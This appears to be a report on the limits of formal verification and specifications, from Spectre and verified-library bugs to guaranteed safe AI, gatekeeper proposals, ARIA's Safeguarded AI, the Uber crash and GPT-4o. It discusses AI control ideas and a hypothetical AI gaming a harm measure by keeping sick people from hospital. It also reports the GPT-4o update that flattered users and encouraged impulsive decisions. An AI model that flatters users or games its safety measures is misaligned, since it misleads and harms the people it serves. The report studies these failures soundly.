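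The Spectre attacks, which Paul Kocher and other researchers disclosed in January 2018, relied on timing. To save time, a modern processor predicts which way a program will branch and starts work on that branch. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the results, but the data it fetched may remain in a small, fast memory called the cache. An attacker can then measure which data loads unusually quickly and infer secrets the processor read while following the wrong branch.

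Suppose a program checks that a requested position lies within a list before it reads the entry there. A proof can show that the program never reads past the end of the list if it assumes, as proofs typically do, that the processor carries out only the steps the program calls for. But a real processor may briefly read past the end while it waits for the result of the check. Most proofs also lacked a property about timing, which would have required a more detailed model of the hardware.

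Spectre was a new way to exploit timing, which experts already knew could reveal secrets. Kocher himself had published timing attacks on cryptography in 1996, and the 2013 proof that the seL4 operating-system kernel controls the flow of information explicitly excluded timing.

Timing remains hard to verify. In *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, Bhargavan (2026) explains that programmers write cryptographic code so that its timing won't depend on secrets, but sophisticated compilers can undo this. His company, Cryspen, does not prove that compiled versions of its libcrux library are free of timing leaks, and it asks customers who are worried about them to get in touch before using the library.

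### Wrong properties: libcrux and a zero-knowledge proof

libcrux also had problems unrelated to timing. According to Symbolic Software's *On the Promises of ‘High-Assurance’ Cryptography* (2026), Cryspen advertised the library as formally verified and as offering "the highest level of assurance". Nadim Kobeissi of Symbolic Software, a firm that audits cryptographic code, examined libcrux and a related Cryspen library, hpke-rs. Kobeissi (2026), in *Verification Theatre*, reports thirteen vulnerabilities, eleven of them new. Nine were in unverified code and four were in verified specification or proof code.

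One of the nine caused real decryption failures in the messaging app Signal. Another disabled a safety check in the code that verifies digital signatures. The official standard limits the size of certain numbers in a signature, to below 130,994 in its smallest version. Symbolic Software's *Even More Bugs in Cryspen's libcrux* (2026) explains that the code doubled one term by mistake, which raised the limit to 262,066. The signature format cannot hold a number above 131,072, so the check could never reject anything. The standard stated the right property, but no proof covered that part of the code.

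The four errors in specification or proof code were of a different kind. One was in the specification for ML-KEM, a method for agreeing on an encryption key that is meant to resist quantum computers. ML-KEM saves space by rounding numbers to d bits, and the receiver expands them again with the formula

decompress(x) = 3329 × x / 2ᵈ, rounded to the nearest whole number

Whole-number division on a computer drops the remainder, so programmers round to the nearest whole number by adding half the divisor before dividing. Here the divisor is 2ᵈ, so the specification should have added 2ᵈ⁻¹. It instead added 1,664, the correct amount for the compression formula, whose divisor is 3,329 (half of that, rounded down, is 1,664). For d = 1 and x = 0, the correct calculation is (0 + 1)/2, which rounds down to 0, but the specification gave (0 + 1,664)/2 = 832.

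The code that people ran used the correct number, so an attempt to prove that it matched the specification should have failed, and someone would probably have found the mistake. But Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs' Verified Code* (2026) reports that the project's build settings accepted the proof without checking it, although the documentation listed the code as verified. The error had been in the specification since its first version in August 2024.

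A wrong specification can do more damage when the code follows it. A zero-knowledge protocol lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing the secret behind it. In *Who Verifies the Verifiers?*, Oechsner, Pereira and Scholl (2025) re-examined one verified implementation, which Pereira had helped develop. They found that the formal definition of "zero knowledge" was deficient for this type of protocol, and that the party checking the statement could recover the secret. They also found that the developers had carried out another proof incorrectly, so an honest party checking the statement could accept a false one. A machine had checked the proofs in both cases.

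Bhargavan published Cryspen's response to Kobeissi's early findings on February 12, 2026, before Symbolic Software reported the specification errors. He wrote that the bugs were in unverified code and that nobody had found any in the verified code. He added that libcrux was still a pre-release and that its documentation identified the verified parts. He said that Cryspen was revising its documentation to describe the guarantees more precisely, and that every change to the code had to pass verification again before the developers accepted it.

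Symbolic Software replied the same day with three errors in the specification and proof code, and added a fourth a week later. It also disputed the claim about verification because it had found no automated run that checked the modules marked as slow. Cryspen corrected the signature check on March 4 and credited the finder. GCVE's *GHSA 435G FCV3 8J26*, a security advisory from the developers, credits Kobeissi with first reporting another bug. According to flyingpenguin's *RustSec Integrity Breach Hides Dangerous Crypto Flaw*, Bhargavan later told The Register that "we did not do great with these advisories".

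Kobeissi's firm sells audits, and its posts about Cryspen are hostile, so its broader judgments about the company deserve some caution. But anyone can check the arithmetic, and Bhargavan's statement about the verified code was wrong, though he was right that most of the bugs were in unverified parts. Kobeissi also examined Amazon's verified cryptographic library and found the same types of failure. The two projects differed in how well they documented what was verified, whether they ran the proofs automatically, and how clearly they told users about the limits.

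### False assumptions: three distributed systems

A distributed system runs on several computers that have to stay consistent even when messages get lost or machines crash. Such systems are hard to get right, which makes them a good test of verification. For *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) spent more than eight months looking for bugs in three verified research prototypes, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. They read the code and tested it with faulty networks and file systems.

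"An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems" reports 16 bugs in three verified systems. Two were in specifications, three were in verification tools, and eleven were in the shim layer, the unverified code that connects the verified program to the operating system and the network. All the shim bugs arose because this layer did not behave as the verified program required.

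One example is Chapar, which stores copies of data on several servers and is supposed to ensure that nobody sees an effect without its cause. Suppose one person posts a question, replacing an earlier entry that read "none", and another person reads the question and posts an answer. Chapar's method assumes a reliable network, but its servers used a type of message that can arrive twice. If the old message containing "none" arrived again after the question, a server would apply it and erase the question. A third person could then read the answer and find no question.

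Verdi had a similar problem with incoming requests. Its shim layer was written as if the operating system would always deliver a request in one piece, but a long request could arrive in several. The server then treated the first piece as a complete request and crashed.

One of the two specification bugs was that IronFleet's specification did not require the system to carry out each request exactly once, so the proof did not rule out a request, such as a payment, being carried out twice.

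### Faults in checkers and supporting software

Fonseca and colleagues found three tool bugs, all involving IronFleet. Two could make the verification tools approve incorrect programs. Incompatible software libraries could trigger one, and a signal from the operating system could trigger the other. Such faults are worrying because the person running the proof sees the usual report of success.

The security company Trail of Bits found a more striking example in Lean. Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2, took mathematicians more than 350 years to prove. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* presents a false proof that fits in a screenshot, and Lean appeared to accept it.

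The false proof relied on a function that extracts part of a string of text. When the starting position was far beyond the end of the string, the function's logical definition gave an empty string, but the compiled version returned the whole original. A proof that used both could therefore show that an empty string equals a non-empty one, and from that contradiction derive any statement, including Fermat's theorem.

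Trail of Bits emphasised that the kernel was not at fault. The false proof needed an option that lets a proof step rely on the result of compiled code, so the user has to trust the compiler as well. Lean lists this as an extra assumption when a user checks what the proof depends on, so a careful reader could have noticed it. Lean's developers fixed the underlying memory problem within about three hours and the disagreement between the two versions within five days.

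The fourth specification error in libcrux could in principle have caused the same kind of contradiction. A formula meant to multiply x by y multiplied x by itself, so 3 times 0 came to 9. The developers had also added an unproved assumption that multiplying by zero gives zero. Together, these imply 9 = 0. In practice, a setting kept the prover from using the formula. Symbolic Software argued that every proof built on the formula was unsound, but it reported no faulty code that had passed verification because of the error. The programs people ran multiplied correctly.

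Translating code for the prover is another weak point. Cryspen's developers write code in Rust, and a tool called hax translates it into the prover's language. For *Verification Facade* (2026), Kobeissi wrote five programs with security gaps. All five compiled, passed their tests and were translated without a warning. In some cases the translated version behaved differently from the original, so a proof about one would not hold for the other. Because he built the programs to exploit these gaps, they show that such failures are possible but not how often they happen by accident.

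### Faults that proofs removed

CompCert is a C compiler whose developers proved that much of it translates programs correctly. Yang, Chen and colleagues spent three years testing C compilers, including CompCert, for *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011). They used Csmith, a tool that writes random C programs, then compiled each program with several compilers and ran every version. If one version's output differed from the others, the compiler that produced it was probably wrong. They reported more than 325 bugs, and every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others.

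CompCert was among the compilers that produced incorrect code, but the bugs were in parts that nobody had proved correct. Yang and colleagues, quoted in *a clever way to find compiler bugs* (2019), say that CompCert had none of the middle-stage bugs they found in every other compiler. By early 2011, after about six years of processor time, Csmith could no longer find any wrong translations in CompCert's development version.

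This is some of the best evidence that verification works, because the researchers tested verified and unverified compilers with the same tool and looked for the kind of error that the proofs should have prevented. It doesn't show that CompCert has no such errors, since Csmith did not generate programs with floating-point numbers, text strings or several other common features. Yang and colleagues also warned that a verified compiler is only as good as the specifications of its source and target languages, which are complex and error-prone.

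Fonseca and colleagues reached a similar result. They looked specifically for errors in the three systems' protocols, the rules by which the computers coordinate, and found none. They found many protocol errors when they reviewed known bugs in mature unverified systems.

Bhargavan's account of HACL*, an older library that Firefox and Linux use, gives some idea of where the remaining faults occur. The library contains about 135,000 lines of code generated from verified sources and 1,800 lines of unverified connecting code, about 1.3 percent of the total. In nine years, the developers twice found errors in the specifications, while users more often reported bugs in the connecting code. Bhargavan, who helped create HACL*, doesn't give an exact count of the bugs.

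The faults are concentrated in code for which nobody had stated a property to prove, such as lean-zip's archive reader or Chapar's network code. Testers partly create this pattern by looking where they expect to find bugs. Fonseca and colleagues built a testing toolkit that skips verified components and focuses on the code around them. It detected 13 of the 16 bugs they found, which suggests that developers who have verified the core of a system should focus much of their testing on the code around it. But in the ML-KEM specification and the zero-knowledge protocol, people had stated a property and got it wrong, so the specifications need testing too.

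### Why the cases give no failure rate

A buyer can't use these cases to estimate how likely a verified program is to fail. To calculate a rate, researchers would need to know how many verified programs exist, how long people have used them, and how many failed. They would also need to know about searches that found nothing, which people are less likely to publish. The number of faults found also depends on the search effort, which ranged from about 19 hours of fuzzing for lean-zip to eight months for the distributed systems.

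The clean results are uncertain too. Fonseca and colleagues warn that three systems and 16 bugs are small numbers to generalise from. If 63 percent of all verified distributed systems contained a protocol error that such a search would reveal, there would be about a 5 percent chance (0.37³) that three systems picked at random were all clean. Finding no such errors in three systems therefore doesn't rule out much lower rates, such as one in three.

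Kobeissi's count of nine and four can't be used to calculate how dangerous unverified code is relative to verified code, because the count depends on how much of each he examined and how closely. The bugs also differ greatly in their effects. One of the nine stopped real messages from being decrypted, while the wrong ML-KEM specification did not affect any running program.

Derek Jones raised a further objection to the distributed-systems study in *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), posted to a mailing list for safety engineers. Jones argued that researchers should compare verified systems with systems checked by other techniques, to find which technique produces the most reliable software for the same resources. Proofs can take experts years, and a team that spent those years on testing and review would also remove many bugs. Neither the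 compiler study nor the distributed-systems study compared techniques on an equal budget, so they show that proofs can remove certain faults but not that proofs take the fewest resources to do so.

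## Whether the choice of properties can itself be proved right

Since people can leave a property out or state it wrongly, they might hope to prove that their list of properties is complete. A general argument suggests that any such proof would rest on another choice that nobody had proved:

1. To prove that a list of properties is complete, people need a formal statement of what completeness requires. At the crossing, it might be that any controller with these properties prevents collisions between cars.
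2. Someone has to choose that statement, because the proof doesn't supply it.
3. The choice can be wrong. The statement about cars leaves out pedestrians, so a list could pass the test and still omit them.
4. To prove that the statement is right, people need a further formal statement of what it has to include, and someone has to choose that one too.
5. However often they repeat this, the chain ends in a statement that somebody chose and nobody proved.

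The same regress appears in set notation. Let L be the behaviours the list allows and A the acceptable behaviours. The list leaves out nothing that matters if L ⊆ A, meaning everything it allows is acceptable. Anyone who could write A down exactly wouldn't need the list, because they could verify the system against A directly. In practice A is an informal idea, and people replace it with a formal approximation, A₁. A proof that L ⊆ A₁ establishes that L ⊆ A only if A₁ ⊆ A, which is the original problem with A₁ in place of L.

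Some choices are less doubtful than others, despite the regress. Mathematicians also start from axioms they don't prove, and few people would dispute Ladkin's definition of a greatest common divisor. It is easier to judge whether "no car hits a pedestrian" is a sensible requirement than to judge forty rules about lamps. The practical question is how large and difficult the remaining choice is.

### The dispute over program proofs

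Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis made an early version of this argument in "Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs" (1979). They mainly argued that mathematicians trust a theorem because colleagues read the proof, use the result and find the mistakes, and that nobody would do this for thousands of lines of tedious program proof. They also pointed out that people's needs are informal while a program is formal, so somebody has to get from one to the other by a step that can't itself be formal. They added that when a program fails during development, designers revise the program and the specification in light of each other, so agreement between the two is weaker evidence than it looks.

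Edsger Dijkstra, a leading advocate of program proofs, called an early version of the paper "a political pamphlet from the middle ages". Steve Omohundro, who now argues for proofs of AI safety, has written that the paper set computer science back by decades. Machine checking has since addressed much of the complaint about unread proofs. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) cites a proof checker of only 300 lines, short enough for people to read even if they never read the proofs it checks. But a checker doesn't help with the informal step. If machines read the proofs, the specification most needs the critical readers that De Millo and his colleagues described.

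In 1985 Smith complained that nobody had a theory of how a model relates to the world. That complaint applies at every step of the regress, because each new statement of completeness is written in terms of some model. In "Program Verification: The Very Idea" (1988), the philosopher James Fetzer went further and argued that proof can never guarantee a running program's performance, because a proof can establish facts about an abstract machine, but only observation can show how a physical machine will behave.

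Ten computer scientists, including Nancy Leveson, replied in an angry letter that Fetzer had distorted the practice and goals of verification. Researchers at Computational Logic, a Texas company, gave a more constructive answer in 1989, when they published proofs linking a compiler, an assembler and a processor design, so that a proof about a program could extend to the hardware design. Fetzer's point still held for the physical chip, but the work greatly reduced what a user had to assume about the layers between the program and the chip. Other researchers have tried something similar for the choice of properties.

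### Altering a design to find missing properties

Engineers can find some gaps in a specification without first thinking of a danger, by checking whether every input gets a response and whether any input gets contradictory ones. In 1996 Mats Heimdahl and Leveson published an automatic version of this check, which they applied to the requirements for TCAS II, airliners' collision-avoidance system. The same kind of check could have found the gap in Farchi's bank specification, which allowed no result for a transfer from an account to itself.

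At the crossing, a program could check that a rule covers each of the 36,864 combinations of lights, modes and inputs. The engineers would then find any missing rule, such as one for an ambulance signal during a restart, but not that the detector misses a bicycle containing too little iron. In that case the controller receives the input "no vehicle", which a rule already covers. Likewise, the system at Thule had a defined response to the moon's echo, which was to raise the alarm.

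Another method is to change the design deliberately and check whether every property still holds. If so, the specification doesn't depend on what the engineers changed, and they can ask whether it should. In 1999, Yatin Hoskote and colleagues proposed a version for hardware that flips the value of one signal in one state of a circuit and counts that state as covered if the specification then fails.

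The crossing controller goes through four steps, in which the two roads' lights are green and red, amber and red, red and green, then red and amber. Changing one light in one step to either of its other two colours gives 4 × 2 × 2 = 16 altered designs. Only two of them violate the original property, that the roads never show green together. One of the 14 that pass shows amber and green in the second step. Cars may still be entering on amber when the other road gets its green light, so an engineer looking at this design would see that the property is too weak. A stronger property is that at least one road always shows red. The engineer can keep adding properties until no altered design passes.

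| Properties in the specification | Altered designs that fail | Altered designs that pass |
|---|---|---|
| The roads never show green together | 2 | 14 |
| At least one road always shows red | 8 | 8 |
| The same, and a green light always turns amber before red | 12 | 4 |
| The same, and each road gets a green light in every cycle | 16 | 0 |

The final specification is much better than the first, and the engineer reached it without a list of accidents. But a controller with a one-second amber phase still passes. The model has no clock, so none of the alterations changes how long a light lasts. Adding a clock would expose that gap, but not the danger to pedestrians, because the design contains nothing about pedestrians to alter.

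Someone also has to judge what each surviving alteration means, because the method can't distinguish a missing property from a freedom that designers ought to keep. Suppose the altered design adds a step after each amber in which both roads show red. It passes all the properties, and it is safer than the original because it gives cars time to clear the junction. An engineer who treated it as a gap and wrote a property to exclude it would rule out the safer design.

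### Proving that a new design matches an old one

Engineers can avoid listing properties by proving that a new program does the same as one that people already trust:

for every input x, new(x) = old(x)

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an AI system that translates programs from C into Rust, a language that prevents many memory errors. The specification would require the two programs to be equivalent and the new one to be free of certain classes of security vulnerability. Requiring equivalence covers behaviour that nobody thought to describe, but someone still has to list the classes of vulnerability.

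A new program proved equivalent to an old one will reproduce the old one's errors. Suppose the old program calculates ages by subtracting two-digit years. For someone born in 1960, it would have given 99 − 60 = 39 in 1999 and 0 − 60 = −60 in 2000, and an equivalent program would have to do the same. The alternative is to require the new program to do what the old one was meant to do. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest this for replacing insecure infrastructure, where the specification would be the "intended function" of the old code and a lack of bugs. Somebody then has to decide which behaviours were intended. An AI system could propose an answer, but a person would still have to judge it.

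People also choose what makes a new program equivalent to the old one. Dalrymple and colleagues require equivalence only for the "relevant program state". If that leaves out timing, the new program could leak secrets through its timing even if the old one did not.

Despite these limits, an old program can be a better standard than a new specification. After years of use, it has run in situations its designers never planned for, and users have complained about many of its faults. If someone had proved that the ACAS Xu networks matched their table closely enough, people could have trusted the networks as much as they trusted the table, but the networks would also have inherited any bad advice in it. Comparison with an old program is much less helpful for a general-purpose AI assistant, because nobody has a trusted program that already answers every question well.

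### Permitting only listed actions

Engineers who list what a machine may do and forbid everything else rule out even actions they never thought of, which a list of forbidden dangers would allow. For example, Smith's refrigerator that throws projectiles would break a contract that allows it only to cool its contents, hum and switch on a light, even if the buyer had never imagined projectiles.

Omohundro has suggested this approach for machines that synthesise DNA. A biosafety board would approve a list of sequences, and a checker in front of the machine would reject all others. A proof that the checker does this would cover every dangerous sequence missing from the list, including ones no biologist has thought of. But the machine would also reject harmless and useful new sequences until the board had examined them.

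Tegmark and Omohundro ask whether the principle of least privilege could become a formal specification too. Under this standard computer security principle, each user or program has access only to what it needs for its legitimate purpose. To make that precise, someone would have to decide what each program's legitimate purpose is.

Permitted actions can still do harm in combination. Suppose an AI agent may take 20 actions, including reading a customer's file and sending an email. Either may be harmless alone, but together they can leak the customer's data. There are 20⁵, or 3.2 million, possible sequences of five actions, and the people who approved the 20 actions have not considered every sequence. Similarly, someone could order permitted DNA fragments and join them elsewhere, and the proof about the machine would still be valid.

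Entries in a list of permitted actions can also be too broad. Permission to send an email covers every possible message unless someone restricts the contents, which makes the agent less useful. If a chatbot can only write text, its list would have one entry and provide no protection against deception.

### Bounding harm in a model of the world

A broader approach is to specify the harm itself and have a computer look for anything that could cause it. This is the main idea of "guaranteed safe AI", as Dalrymple and colleagues set it out. The *world model* describes how the AI system's outputs affect the world, and it can be a set of models when people are unsure which is right. The *safety specification* defines which of those effects are acceptable. The *verifier* produces either a proof or a limit on the probability of failure.

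One form the guarantee could take is

for every model M in the set, P_M(harm) ≤ p

where P_M(harm) is the probability, according to model M, that the system causes harm, and p is the highest risk that society accepts. The verifier can check a whole system in advance or approve its outputs one at a time. While the system runs, a monitor can compare what happens with the model's predictions. If they differ, a simpler backup controller can take over and bring the system to a safe state.

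A property like this can reveal hazards that nobody has listed. Suppose the waterworks adopts the property that nobody inhales a dangerous amount of chlorine. Its world model includes the chemicals that arrive on site, the ways a driver can connect a hose, and a general library of chemical reactions. A complete search would find that a driver could connect a hose so that acid enters the bleach tank, and that the resulting reaction produces chlorine gas. Nobody at the waterworks would have to think of this accident, because chemists had already recorded the reaction for other reasons and the verifier would combine it with the possible hose connections.

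So broad properties weaken the claim that checking covers only what people anticipated. The team no longer has to anticipate the particular accident, but its model has to contain everything needed to produce that accident. If the model assumes that every delivery contains what the invoice lists, the search will not find the acid. At Optima Belle, a model with the supplier's wrong decomposition temperature would have allowed a valid proof that the dryer could not explode.

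Dalrymple and colleagues require the world model to cover all potential future effects relevant to the specification and, where feasible, to overestimate them. The verifier can't confirm that a model meets this requirement, because it works only with the effects the model contains. This is step 4 of the regress, and the statement nobody can prove here is "the model contains every relevant effect."

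### How much error in the model matters

Dalrymple and colleagues propose including uncertainty about the model in the guarantee. In a simple example, the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. A system proved safe for n steps is then safe in the real world with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

If ε is 1 in 1,000 and the system takes 1,000 steps, the formula gives a minimum of about 37 percent. At one step a second, 1,000 steps would take less than 17 minutes. For a guarantee of 99.9 percent over a year, ε would have to be about 1 in 32 billion. The real system may be much safer than the minimum, since many errors in a model are harmless. But the engineers still need a value for ε, and they can't calculate it from the model, because it has to allow for effects the model leaves out. They would face the same completeness uncertainty as the analysts of nuclear plants.

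One way to reduce the error would be to derive world models from the laws of physics. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who says that a proof based on physics might lose its relevance when physicists next revise their theories. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that current theories are reliable within certain limits, and that the specification can require the system to stay within them. They accept that physics alone isn't enough. Whether a molecule is poisonous, for example, depends on facts about human cells that people have to learn from observation.

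People are even harder to model than molecules. The proposal is to describe a set of things a person might do and require the system to be safe for all of them. Whoever chooses the set faces the same trade-off the ACAS Xu researchers faced in deciding how the other aircraft could fly.

Dalrymple and colleagues respond to the objection that the world is too complex to model by arguing that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. They also argue that if an AI system can carry out complicated and dangerous plans reliably, then sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. The first reply is sound, but the second has a gap, because an AI system could succeed with an accurate model of one route to a disaster, while the verifier needs a model that covers all of them.

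### What counts as harm

Even a perfect world model would not settle what to count as harm. Dalrymple and colleagues call "harm" a vague term with controversial borderline cases, and give the example of a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful can depend on many facts about the world. They consider requiring only that the chatbot never give advice it believes to be harmful, but then the verifier would need a reliable way to extract beliefs from a neural network.

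A measurable substitute creates a different problem, because a system can improve the measure without reducing harm. Suppose a city defines harm as the number of people admitted to hospital and asks an AI system to keep that number low. Fewer admissions normally mean healthier people, but the system could also reduce admissions by persuading sick people to stay at home. Dalrymple and colleagues cite Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less reliable once people make it a target, and conclude that a specification may need to be highly accurate when the system is good at planning.

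The definition also needs a baseline. In *Safeguarded AI*, the plan for a British research programme, Ammann gives the example of limiting the probability of a harmful outcome relative to what would happen if the system did nothing. Suppose 100 people a month would fall ill if the waterworks added no chlorine. By this measure, a controller that never starts the dosing pump would cause no additional illness and would satisfy any limit on harm. Measured against a normally working plant, the same controller would be responsible for all 100 cases. The mathematics is equally precise with either baseline, and somebody has to choose which one to use.

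Dalrymple and colleagues suggest ways to make such choices easier. Developers could check a system against several specifications at once, or use AI to generate cases in which two candidate specifications give different answers. This would help, because people are often better at judging a concrete case than a formula. But, like comparing two teams' hazard lists, it can't reveal a hazard that both leave out. If both specifications cover only people who drink the water, both will allow a gas cloud over the delivery driver, and the comparison will never expose the problem.

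### Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal

Tegmark and Omohundro want hardware to enforce the specifications. Powerful computer chips would run only software that carries a proof of safety, and drones, laboratories and factories would check for a proof before acting. A "provable contract" would set the rules for each device, and higher-level contracts would govern how people could change those rules. A top-level contract might express basic human values. AI could write the code and the proofs, but people, with help from AI, would remain responsible for the specifications.

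They call this the only path to controllable artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most tasks). Part of their argument relies on Gödel's completeness theorem, which states that anything true in every model of a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. They reason that, because computers have finitely many states, a safety property with no proof can be violated in some way, and a sufficiently powerful AI system may find it. This is a good reason to want proofs of the properties people have stated, but it gives no protection against hazards those properties leave out. The "completeness" in the theorem's name refers to the rules of logic, not to whether the axioms or the property describe everything that matters.

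Tegmark and Omohundro accept that "don't harm humans" is hard to specify, and recommend starting with easier properties, such as that nobody can gain access to a computer without valid credentials. They also mention that for 15 years the code meant to prevent an unauthorised launch of American nuclear missiles was 00000000. Anyone who guessed eight zeros would have had a valid code, so the credentials property can hold even when the credentials are easy to guess or have been stolen.

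### The critics and Omohundro's reply

Andrew Dickson, who has criticised both papers, argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols and not to the physical world. His example is the software that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. Engineers used a verification tool to show that the program would not fail because of certain internal errors, but they had no proof that the rover would land safely. He also doubts that anyone can model the most worrying threats. To prove that a new virus is harmless, he says, researchers would have to simulate years of its effects on a human body. In 2022 one of the most advanced simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell.

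How far Dickson's objection applies depends on which property people want to prove. Dalrymple and colleagues describe DNA machines that cannot make "certain pathogens". This property requires a list of sequences but no simulation of the body. Elsewhere they propose rejecting any sequence that could help someone make a substance harmful to human health. The objection is much stronger against this second property, which is also the one that would cover dangers not on the list.

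Dickson also asks how a customer would know that a proof describes the machine in front of them. The machine might contain a manufacturing defect or a hidden back door, and a company could run a different AI system from the one it verified. He concludes that such guarantees would need intensive, continuous inspections. Ammann treats the same problem as an open research question.

Hatfield-Dodds, whose talk argued that verification moves the problem into the world model, also objected that the internal numbers of large neural networks are intractable to verify. He regards AI systems that only solve the problems they are given as unstable and uncompetitive with systems that pursue their own goals.

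Omohundro has replied that this reverses his argument. He claims that a complex system without a proof of safety is very likely to be unsafe, and that powerful AI systems are likely to find and exploit its weaknesses. He does not claim that formal verification makes safety easy. He agrees that direct proofs about the largest networks are probably impractical, so he wants a "gatekeeper" between the network and the world. The network can calculate solutions by any method, but it has to submit a proof with each one, and the gatekeeper lets the solution take effect only if the proof is valid.

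Omohundro says engineers in every discipline deal with the complexity of the world by designing systems that simple models describe well. Chip designers, for example, follow rules that give strong guarantees about how their chips behave. He denies proposing an automatic judge of which DNA sequences are safe for people, and says the gatekeeper would only enforce the biosafety board's list. He also argues that AI systems that accept formal problems and return proved solutions can solve any problem people want solved, without having goals of their own.

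The gatekeeper is a good answer to the objection about large networks, since a small checker doesn't need to understand how a solution was found. The reply about DNA also makes the guarantee more believable, but by giving the hardest judgment back to people. In the 2023 paper, Tegmark and Omohundro imagined that AI systems for biochemistry would produce only designs that were "provably safe for humans". With an approved list, the proof shows that the machine follows the board's decisions, and whether those decisions are safe depends on the board. Even if every system without a proof is unsafe, a system with one may also be unsafe.

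### Safeguarded AI in 2026

The largest test of these ideas in this report is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public research funder. The programme began in mid-2024 under David Dalrymple, first author of the guaranteed safe AI paper. ARIA originally planned to build a gatekeeper that would use scientific world models and mathematical proofs to reduce the risks of other AI systems. The agency wanted safety guarantees like those people expect for nuclear power and passenger aviation.

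The programme has since narrowed its applications. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, ARIA announced in November 2025 that it would stop investing in specialised AI systems and spend more on general tools for modelling and verification, because AI was advancing faster than it had expected. According to Ammann, who has taken over as director, this moved £18 million out of machine learning. She also considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before. According to its *Safeguarded AI* page, ARIA has dropped a planned second round of funding for applications in physical systems, such as energy grids, and now gives priority to cybersecurity. Its latest call, open until July 1, 2026, was for teams to build and verify security-critical components and teams to attack them.

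These changes don't show that guarantees about the physical world are impossible. ARIA attributes them to the pace of AI progress, and existing projects on physical systems will run to their planned end. But in cybersecurity, people can state many useful properties without defining harm to a human, so success there would be only weak evidence that the broader properties can work.

The new plan also focuses more on the people who choose the properties. Ammann expects that as AI systems take over the search for proofs, trust will concentrate in "the specs and surrounding assumptions", which people will have to examine carefully. The programme therefore includes work on tools that show reviewers unusual cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions. It also includes research on how to combine the views of people who disagree about acceptable risks. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

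## AI failures that the checks were not looking for

Developers check today's large AI systems mainly by testing them, because nobody knows how to prove most of the properties people care about. As with a proof, somebody has to choose what to test for. When an AI system fails in a way the checks did not cover, a broader search might have found the danger if nobody had thought of it beforehand. If somebody had, the organisation needed to turn that knowledge into a check or act on it in some other way.

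### A pedestrian away from a crossing: Uber, 2018

On the evening of March 18, 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any marked crossing. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 107 metres away and travelling at 44 miles per hour. Even within the limits Uber had placed on the software's braking, the car could have stopped in about 41 metres.

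The software failed to brake because it did not predict that the woman would walk into the car's path. It predicted movement from an object's earlier positions and from a goal that depended on the object's type, such as following the lane for a vehicle. It assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crossing, but could still predict their path from their speed as long as it kept classifying them as pedestrians. It never classified the woman as a pedestrian, but switched several times between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle", and discarded her earlier positions at each switch.

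The software recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. It then suppressed braking for one second, a delay Uber had added because it feared false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. The safety operator in the driver's seat was looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a video.

The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a technical document from the same investigation, notes that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". People at Uber already knew about this hazard. Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, operators had occasionally met people crossing the road outside crosswalks, and Uber's training prepared operators for them. The company relied on operators to handle the hazard and did not build it into the software's predictions.

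That arrangement relied on the operator paying attention. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to respond, but research had long shown that people are poor at monitoring automation, especially when it rarely fails. Uber had cut the crew from two people to one about five months earlier, and it switched off Volvo's own emergency braking during tests to avoid possible radar interference. Supervisors rarely watched the in-car videos of the operators. The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate risk assessment as a contributing factor.

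Uber's crash record would not have revealed the danger. The NTSB counted 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber cars in autonomous mode, and in 33 of them another vehicle hit the Uber car. None involved an Uber car hitting a person. After the death, Uber changed the software to allow for people crossing anywhere and to keep track of their earlier positions. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new version began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. Uber ran that simulation knowing what had gone wrong, so the result is weak evidence of how the car would handle a different hazard.

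### A risk discussed but not measured: GPT-4o, 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI, which develops ChatGPT, released an update to its model GPT-4o that made it flatter people, agree with their doubts and encourage anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company checked the update. Automated tests covered mathematics, coding, conversation and personality. The safety tests that could block a release concentrated on malicious users, though they also covered questions about subjects like suicide and health. Experts talked to the model, and a small group of users tried it. The automated results generally looked good and the users seemed to like the model. Some of the experts said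 it felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway and later called this "the wrong call".

None of the release tests tracked *sycophancy*, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. OpenAI had discussed this risk for some time, and its published rules for the model's behaviour discouraged it, but nobody had made avoiding it a requirement for releasing an update. Outside researchers knew about the risk too, and in 2023 Mrinank Sharma and colleagues had shown that people sometimes prefer a well-written flattering answer to a correct one.

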